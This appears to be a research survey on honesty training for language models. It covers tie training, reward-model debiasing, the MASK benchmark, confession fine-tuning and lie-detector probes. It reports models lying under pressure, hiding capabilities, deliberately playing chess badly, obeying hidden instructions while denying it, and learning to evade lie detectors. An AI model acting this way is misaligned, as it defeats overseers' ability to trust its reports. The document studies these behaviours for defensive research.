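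In the earlier example, half of the lies were too subtle for the model to detect, and the hedging weight settled at about 2.2. If 30% of the data are now ties in which one answer is hedged, then of every 100 pairs, 35 contain a lie too subtle for the model and 30 are ties. In all 65 of these pairs, the only difference the model can detect is hedging. The hedged answer wins about 72% of them instead of 90%, so the best-fitting weight falls to 0.92, which is less than half its earlier value but still above zero.

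Moya and colleagues, whose theory explained how cues gain weight, proved a more general version. If a share $t$ of the pairs are ties, and the squared difference in the cue is on average $k$ times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs, then in a simple case the weight shrinks to at most

$$\frac{1-t}{(1-t) + t\,k}$$

of its former size. With 30% ties, this is 70% when $k$ is 1 and 32% when $k$ is 5. A tie between two answers with very different styles is therefore worth much more than a tie between two similar ones. The proof requires small leads, as before, and a further condition on how the features interact.

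They tested this on the hotel task, in which irrelevant details such as lobby size had predicted the better hotel during training. Informative ties were pairs of hotels that were about equally good but differed as much as possible in their irrelevant details.

| Training data | Details as in training | Details uninformative | Details reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
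| With 30% less informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The ties improved accuracy on reversed details by 23 points without lowering it on the original kind of pair. Extra data can't fully explain the gain, because the less informative ties added just as many pairs and helped less. The scores still differ across the three columns, so the ties probably didn't entirely remove the influence of the irrelevant details. With the small neural network, accuracy on reversed cues rose from about 25% to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data.

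### Finding and choosing ties

For most preference data, it is hard to know whether two answers are equally good. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about this work, pointed out that developers can observe only whether an answer looks good, not whether it is good. The commenter imagined a quick impression that correlates with true quality at 0.8 and a careful review that correlates at 0.95. Answers tied under careful review would still differ in the quick impression, so training on them should reduce the model's reliance on it. The post's author agreed, and accepted that ties can't improve a model beyond what the careful review can detect.

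Contrast pairs make this easier because the truth is in the prompt. A developer can take an honest answer, have a language model change its length and tone, and check that every fact in it still agrees with the background. Two lies can also form a tie. The short lie about the tests and the long one are about equally deceptive, so neither should win because of its style. But Moya and colleagues acknowledge that building ties systematically at scale is an open problem. In their experiments, they built ties by hand or used simple rules based on cues they already knew about.

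A follow-up from October 2026, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), looks at which ties to use when there are more than a developer wants to train on. The push from a tie is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the lead that the model currently gives one of the answers, so a tie that the model already scores as equal does nothing. This suggests a cheap method:

1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs alone.
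2. Have it score both answers in every candidate tie.
3. Keep the ties with the largest difference in score, whichever answer is ahead.
4. Train a new model, from the original starting point, on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

A second task used pairs of safe and unsafe answers, in which the safe one always won. The researchers inserted emojis so that the safe answer usually had more of them in training and fewer in the test. With 500 ties, accuracy on reversed cues was as follows:

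| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones. A method that needs more computation, because it estimates how each tie would change the model's reliance on cues, did about as well on hotels and slightly worse on emojis. Both tasks used a model with about a billion parameters and cues that the researchers controlled. Selecting ties also requires a supply of reliable ones to choose from.

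A checker may miss a lie in one answer and wrongly mark the pair as a tie. If the model has detected the lie, the two answers could have very different scores, which would make the method more likely to select the pair. The random label would then train the model to ignore the lie. A developer should probably read the selected ties before using them.

### Can two answers tie on honesty if one hedges more?

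The apologetic answer and the short one differ in tone and length, but both express the agent's certainty about the failures. Hedges are harder to vary because a hedge is honest only if it matches the agent's doubt.

Suppose an agent has read in the output that two tests failed, but only suspects that the refund rounding caused the failures. "I think two of the tests failed" is then too hedged, and "The refund rounding caused the failures" is too certain. Neither sentence counts as equal to a version whose wording fits what the agent knows.

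If a developer treated such pairs as ties anyway and labelled them at random, an answer with a hedge that fits the agent's doubt would be preferred no more often than one without it. The model would learn to give hedging no credit. This would be better than favouring every hedge, but it would also weaken the tendency to hedge when unsure, which honest answers need.

Ties can safely include hedges if both answers express the same degree of confidence. "I think the rounding change caused this" and "The rounding change probably caused this" are close enough. One answer could also put the doubt in a separate sentence or add several polite words. Such ties can remove a preference for particular phrases or for long-winded doubt, but they can't balance the amount of doubt, because it has to be the same in both answers.

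For the amount of doubt an answer expresses, ordinary pairs with a clear winner make more sense, provided the plain and hedged answers win equally often. The plain answer should win when the model knows something, and the hedged answer should win when it is unsure. Leng and colleagues built pairs balanced this way to reduce overconfidence. For honesty, though, the labels should come from the model's own confidence, which a developer could estimate as in Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. Nobody seems to have tested either kind of pair for this purpose.

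### Removing a direction from a reward model

All of these methods change the training pairs. Fein and colleagues instead edited five finished reward models. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, the activation $h$, and computes the score from it. To find the direction in $h$ that corresponds to a cue, Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for answers with the cue, subtracted the average for answers without it, and rescaled the result to length 1. With this direction $p$, the edited activation is

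$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

The product $p^\top h$ measures how strongly the cue is present in the answer, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to remove. If the score is a weighted sum $w^\top h$, the edit lowers it by $\alpha\,(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$. When $w^\top p = 0$, the score doesn't depend on the cue direction, so the edit leaves it unchanged. In the test-suite example, the short and the apologetic honest answers could help define a direction for apologies.

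This worked reasonably well for length, for position (the place of an answer in a list of options) and for expressions of uncertainty. These reward models had heavily penalized hedges. After the edit removed that general penalty, each model scored the direct version higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged version higher where it had not.

The edits cost little on RewardBench 2, a newer general test, where average accuracy was 70.1% before and 69.3% after removing all three biases together. But the right strength varies from one model to the next. In another experiment, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer, and measured whether a reward model preferred higher confidence on the questions it could answer. They then removed the directions for the confidence statements. A higher correlation is better:

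| Reward model | No edit | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Removing the direction completely doubled the correlation for the first model and more than halved it for the other two. The direction evidently contained some useful information about confidence as well as the bias, and too strong an edit removed both.

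Flattery was hard to remove with this method for a similar reason. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored agreement in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they got right without the suggestion. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. They also class a bias toward the writing style of particular language models as hard to remove, because it can come from many sources that depend on the prompt. Its average correlation with the score was only about 0.1, but for some models it reached 0.2 to 0.4. If different models write the honest and deceptive answers in an honesty dataset, the resulting bias would be hard to correct afterwards.

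The method also needs a separate reward model. One could try something similar on a model trained with DPO, but these experiments don't cover that.

### When removing one bias creates another

Correcting for length can go too far. Fein and colleagues compared an incorrect answer to a school mathematics problem with two correct ones, a concise version averaging 171 words and a wordy version averaging 477. The oldest of their five reward models ranked the correct answer first more often when it was long. Several of the newer ones did so more often when it was concise, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the old preference for length, and seem to have replaced it with a penalty. In honesty training, such a penalty would lower the score of an answer that needs extra sentences to report what went wrong.

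Their edit partly corrects both errors. In the oldest model, the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07, but in one of the newer models it rose from 0.27 to 0.31. That model generally scored longer answers higher but penalized long correct answers in mathematics, so a single correlation across all prompts would have suggested the wrong correction.

Even a well-targeted correction can shift the problem to another cue. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. The penalties shortened the answers, as intended, but they also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without a penalty,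 confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty caused the shift.

One possible explanation is that expressing doubt makes a response longer. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is roughly ten tokens long, so the larger penalty deducts about 0.8 points for it. A model penalized for length may drop such phrases first, whether or not it is unsure.

This kind of damage is hard to see in the usual tests of a correction, which score a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another cue and an over-correction can all give identical results on such a set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The differences appear only in new answers from a model trained on the corrected reward. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to rule out these two failures.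 They recommend generating new answers from at least two starting models and tracking length, confidence and flattery together, along with correctness. A developer who has balanced length in a set of honesty pairs would therefore also check how often the trained model hedges on questions it can't answer.

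## How can one tell whether a trained model has become honest?

Developers often check preference training by holding back some pairs and testing whether the trained model scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. The hotel experiment by Moya and colleagues showed that this test can't distinguish a model that has learned honesty from one that has learned a cue, because the held-back pairs contain the same cues as the training pairs.

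Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have learned honesty or a cue, and that either kind of model would rank 95% of the held-back pairs correctly. A score of 95% then leaves the odds at 1 to 1, however many pairs there are. If the developer reverses the cue in every pair, a model that learned honesty would still rank 95% correctly, but a model that learned the cue would rank only 5% correctly. A single correct answer then moves the odds to 19 to 1 in favor of honesty. But the developer has to know about the cue to reverse it.

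Held-out pairs also test only how a model ranks answers it didn't write. A model might rank an honest report above a false one and still write the false one when it has a reason to.

Anthropic ran into a related problem with misbehaviour in general when it trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its safety tests. The model behaved better on that test but no better on separate automated audits. Such training is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much.

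### Comparing statements with beliefs

The MASK benchmark tests what a model says when it has a reason to lie. In the earlier example, a souvenir company wants a brochure to say that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1933. Ren and colleagues would call this a pressure prompt. Applied to the bridge, their procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model the pressure prompt.
2. Ask it neutrally, three times, when the bridge opened. For yes-or-no facts, also ask two indirect questions.
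3. Have another language model record which date each answer commits to, if any. A phrase such as "some people say" doesn't count as a commitment.
4. Count a lie if the neutral answers agree with one another and the answer under pressure contradicts them.

The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, and accuracy is scored separately. A test of knowledge can't replace a test of honesty, because across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60).

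In the original MASK results, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of the examples and Grok 2 in 63%, with eight other models in between. Those models are now old, and according to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, only a few of the newer leading models have a reported MASK score. The rates also don't describe everyday use. Scale Labs, part of the company that built MASK with the Center for AI Safety, says people wrote the prompts adversarially against a list of 2024 models.

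*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) tested open models in 12 settings, some of them drawn from MASK. Qwen3-235B lied in 20% of cases and GPT-OSS-120B in 42%, compared with 26% for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The setting mattered even more than the model, so an overall rate depends heavily on which settings are included. Every model lied more than 76% of the time when it had a reason to hide what it could do, but less than about 32% of the time in settings that tempted it to agree with the user.

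### How a MASK score can rise without more honesty

MASK doesn't count an evasive answer as a lie. No model in its main comparison gave answers that matched its beliefs more than 46% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of the examples, so in at least another 27% it evaded the question or showed no consistent belief.

This matters for honesty training because a model that learns to hedge could improve its score by avoiding commitment. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

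| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| States what it believes | 40 | 30 |
| Evades | 20 | 50 |
| Lies | 40 | 20 |
| MASK score | 60 | 80 |

The model lies half as often, which is an improvement, but it also says what it believes less often. A developer who uses MASK should report all three rates. MASK also doesn't measure lies of omission, so a reply that leaves out a data breach would pass as long as it contains no false statements.

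An answer can also change by chance. Suppose a model is unsure and gives one date 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, whatever the prompt. Its three neutral answers will agree 37% of the time. When they do, its answer under pressure will contradict them 33% of the time, and the test will record a lie even though the pressure had no effect. The indirect questions in MASK should remove some of these cases. A developer can estimate how many remain by asking the neutral question again in place of the pressure prompt and counting the contradictions.

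When Hopkins and colleagues tested whether models changed their answers to agree with a user, many of the changes were probably random. They had GPT-5 review the apparent lies with full information about each case, and it changed about a quarter of the labels.

Training should also improve honesty more than simply asking the model to be honest. When Ren and colleagues told Llama-2-7B to be honest and truthful, its MASK score rose by 12 points.

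### Training a matched control model

If a model lies less after honesty training, the reason may be the honesty in the data, the style of the answers, or the extra training itself. A developer can separate these causes by training a second model on data that match the first model's in everything except honesty, then comparing the two models.

Africa and Pfau did this with falsehoods. They gave the model Qwen 2.5 32B 400 blog posts and told it to reason about each author's gender and commit to an answer. It was wrong 29% of the time. They then built matched training sets in two ways:

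- **Sorting.** One set contained the reasoning that had led to correct answers, and the other the reasoning that had led to wrong ones.
- **Overwriting.** Both sets contained the same 284 pieces of reasoning that had led to correct answers, but in one of them Africa and Pfau reversed the final answer.

In the overwritten sets, only the conclusion differs, so there is no difference in length, tone or hedging for the model to learn.

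The trained models were tested on unrelated tasks, including MASK and 90 questions on topics that Chinese models censor. On the censored topics, all four models repeated the Chinese government's framing about 14 percentage points less often than before training, whether they had learned from true or false conclusions. The result was the same for a second model, Gemma 3 27B, and for other training methods, including DPO on matched pairs.

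The model became more candid about Chinese politics after training on its own correct reasoning about blog authors, but training on false conclusions had the same effect. The improvement must therefore come from something the training sets have in common, such as their format or the extra training itself. Without the false sets, the result would have looked like a success for honesty training.

It is harder to conclude that dishonesty doesn't spread from one subject to another. The model may have learned wrong facts rather than dishonesty, so Africa and Pfau also trained it on 34 persuasive but false answers. For these answers, a probe of the model's internal activity could recover the author's true gender 74% of the time. Only this set made the model repeat the government's framing more often, but it didn't change the MASK results. Africa and Pfau could easily have missed an effect, because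 they used only 34 examples and an incomplete set of tests.

The experiment also concerns only one unusual kind of falsehood. Other researchers, using more harmful material, found that adding as little as 1% misaligned examples to an ordinary training set reduced honest behaviour by more than 20%.

### The same design for honesty training

A similar comparison could test training on contrast pairs. In the test-suite example, the log alone determines which answer is honest. A developer could therefore train two models on the same answers with the same labels, and vary only the logs:

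| | Honesty training | Style control |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | Long and apologetic | The same |
| Rejected answer | Short and confident | The same |
| Log in the prompt | Always supports the chosen answer | Supports each answer in half of the pairs |
| What predicts the label | Honesty and style | Style alone |

Suppose the original model lies in 40% of MASK examples, the model with honesty training in 25%, and the style control in 28%. Honesty training seems to have reduced lying by 15 points compared with the original model, but by only 3 compared with the control. With 1,000 examples per model and independent errors, the standard error of the 3-point difference is about 2 points, so it could be due to chance. The developer would also need several training runs of each kind, because two runs on the same data can give different results.

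The control isn't perfect, because half of its chosen answers are lies, and training on them may make the model less honest. A third model could learn from pairs of answers that differ in style but are equally honest. If the two controls lie at different rates, training on lies probably affected the first control's honesty.

### Evidence that honesty training carries over

Africa and Pfau reported a null result, but in several other studies honesty training improved behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) introduced self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. The trained models also admitted to hidden objectives in tasks where they acted as agents, although the training data contained only factual questions.

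Chaurasia, Tan and Li later varied one part of this method. They trained two versions of GPT-4.1 to admit wrong answers, using the same questions and wording for both. The wrong answers were GPT-4.1's own mistakes for one version and "foreign" answers, which GPT-4.1 never gives, for the other.

When nothing discouraged confession, both trained versions and the untrained model reliably admitted wrong answers, so a developer who ran only that test would have seen no difference. Chaurasia and colleagues then told the models to defend an answer and conceal any mistake. The version trained on mistakes other than its own still confessed 48 points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The gap was only 5 points for the version trained on its own mistakes, the same as for the untrained model.

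Because both versions learned the same confessions, wording alone can't explain why one did better. This partly controls for style and counts against the idea that such training teaches only a way of talking. But the training also taught the better version to give wrong answers as well as to admit them. On questions that GPT-4.1 could normally answer, a version trained on foreign mistakes was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for one trained on its own mistakes and 9% for the untrained model. The experiment also used only one underlying model and usually one training run per version.

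The largest reported gain comes from a study Anthropic published in November 2025 on models that behaved dishonestly in various ways. According to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary by the education site DAIR.AI, fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65% across five test settings. The summary does not mention a control for style.

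### Confessions to things that never happened

Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, question part of this evidence. They studied a type of model that Anthropic had also used, which is trained to obey instructions hidden in a user's message and to deny doing so. Their version, based on Llama 3.3 70B, obeyed 81% of the hidden instructions and admitted doing so less than 1% of the time.

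A rise in confessions does not by itself show that a model has become more honest. After self-report fine-tuning, the model confessed in 59% of the cases with a hidden instruction (103 cases) but now obeyed the instruction in only 8% (14 cases), so at least 89 of the confessions were false. It also confessed in 28% of the cases with no hidden instruction.

Training on Anthropic's general honesty data had a similar effect, and so did training on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. With just 500 Alpaca examples, obedience fell to about 8%. Almost any further training removed the hidden behaviour.

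Some of the confessions show that the model had learned to sound as if it were confessing instead of learning to be honest. When asked whether it was following a side objective, it replied, "Yes, my last answer was not the truth", a phrase from its training on factual mistakes. It replied "That was a lie" when asked to expand the sentence "It changed my life".

This doesn't refute Anthropic's result, which covers five settings, but the study didn't report how often its models still obeyed the hidden instructions after training. Some of the rise from 27% to 65% could therefore be false confessions. Ruling this out requires checking whether the model did what it confessed to, and measuring how often it confesses when it has done nothing.

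Length may also play a part in confession training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that trains models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. A researcher on the project later noted that the model grading these reports tended to score longer ones higher. In some tests, the trained model also gave false confessions slightly more often.

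### Models that really do hide something

Chinese models that censor political topics don't have the problem of fragile, artificial lies, because their developers trained them to conceal facts in ordinary use. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. They compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts that an uncensored model had provided and another model had checked.

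Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts before fine-tuning and 73% after fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to Chinese politics. The examples couldn't have taught it those facts, so it must have learned them earlier. This is strong evidence that training on one kind of honesty can improve another.

The improvement from the honesty data is weaker evidence that the honesty in the examples mattered. Casademunt and colleagues also trained the models on Alpaca, which made the answers more truthful too, though less so than the honesty data. When they kept the Alpaca questions but used answers written by DeepSeek, another Chinese model, honesty fell. Who wrote the answers evidently affected honesty even when the training had nothing to do with it.

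Alpaca is a useful control for further training in general, but its answers don't match the honesty data in length, tone or format, so style could still explain part of the gap between the two. Counting revealed facts favours longer answers, as Casademunt and colleagues found with one of their prompting methods, so they also measured how many answers contained a false claim and how accurate the answers were overall. None of their methods removed every falsehood.

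### Looking inside the model

A developer could also try using a probe to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether the model believes what it is saying. This can work in principle, but a probe also learns from labelled examples, so it can pick up surface cues just as a reward model can.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested eight probes from earlier research on Llama 3.3 70B, along with a chat version of one of them. Its researchers built three cue-reversed tests, one for each of these cues:

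- **Likelihood.** True answers are usually more likely than false ones. Here, the prompt contained examples in which false answers earned points, so the false answer became the more likely one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt told the model to play a character with a false belief, such as Nora, who believes that 7 × 6 = 13. The character might or might not say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke this rule, and the wrong one, "[11]", followed it.

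The table gives the AUC for each probe. A value near 0 means that it nearly always ranked false answers above true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
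| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| DolusChat | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe, described below | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each of the earlier probes did worse than guessing on at least one test, most often the compliance test. The DolusChat result is the most relevant to contrast pairs because that probe learned from truthful and deceptive answers to the same prompts. It had by far the largest training set, about 130,000 answers, yet in 97% of comparisons it ranked the false answer with the right brackets above the true one with the wrong brackets. A language model trained on DolusChat might learn something different, but the result shows that a probe can learn a cue other than truth from this dataset.

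### Training examples that force truth and obedience apart

The researchers built the new probe by adding one kind of example to the simple statements in the second row of the table. They turned each statement into a yes-or-no question and told the model always to give the wrong answer. For example, when asked whether Krasnodar is in Russia, the model has to answer "No".

They then inserted both possible answers into the model's side of the conversation, recorded its internal activity after each one, and labelled the answers by fact:

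| Answer | True? | Follows the instruction? | Likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Yes | No | No |
| "No" | No | Yes | Yes |

The model gave the false answer over 99% of the probability it assigned to the two options. A probe that tracked obedience or likelihood would get all of these examples wrong, so training pushed the probe toward tracking something else. Reversed pairs serve the same purpose for a reward model.

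Perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, because the researchers designed the examples with two of the three cues in mind. A better test used almost 9,000 answers from models in their normal role or playing characters such as a flat-earther. The researchers placed true and false answers after the same character description, so a probe couldn't use the description to tell them apart. The new probe had an AUC of 0.98. The probe based on "Did you lie?" fell to 0.33, but the DolusChat probe reached 0.90, so a probe that fails one of the artificial tests can still be useful elsewhere.

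Other cues probably exist that nobody has found. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 on the characters. The tests cover only single replies from models with up to 70 billion parameters. They also count a character's false statement as a lie whenever it contradicts what the model says in its normal role, although a model playing a flat-earther may not be trying to deceive anyone.

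### Familiar lies and new ones

A developer can train the whole language model as a lie detector instead of training a small probe. Hopkins and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B. They showed it conversations, an equal mix of lies and truths, and trained it to answer whether it had lied. The training used half of the types of lie in their data.

The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie in the model's training data, but stayed at about 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the untrained model. More varied training data didn't help, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

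The detectors did best on new lies that resembled the ones they were trained on. A detector trained on models that denied being able to make pictures out of text characters also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly, since both were hiding an ability. A detector trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. Surface similarity predicted these results better than the researchers' categories of lies did.

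Some of the failures may be due to the labels, because a model that gives a false explanation for its answer may have no access to the real reason, and a model playing a spokesperson may not hold the belief it seems to contradict. To reduce this uncertainty, *Did you lie* built 13 test models and used their written reasoning to verify that they believed the opposite of what they said.

Asking a strong model without any special training often works better. Qwen3-235B reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 in the tests by Hopkins and colleagues, and models of all sizes did better when asked whether another AI had lied. Casademunt and colleagues found much the same with censored models. When the prompt presented a censored model's false answers as someone else's, the model could judge them almost as well as an uncensored model could.

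A developer who wants to check a trained model with one of these detectors should keep that detector out of the training. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* found that training a model against a lie detector can make the model honest or make it evade the detector. The developer can't tell which has happened from a good score on that same detector.
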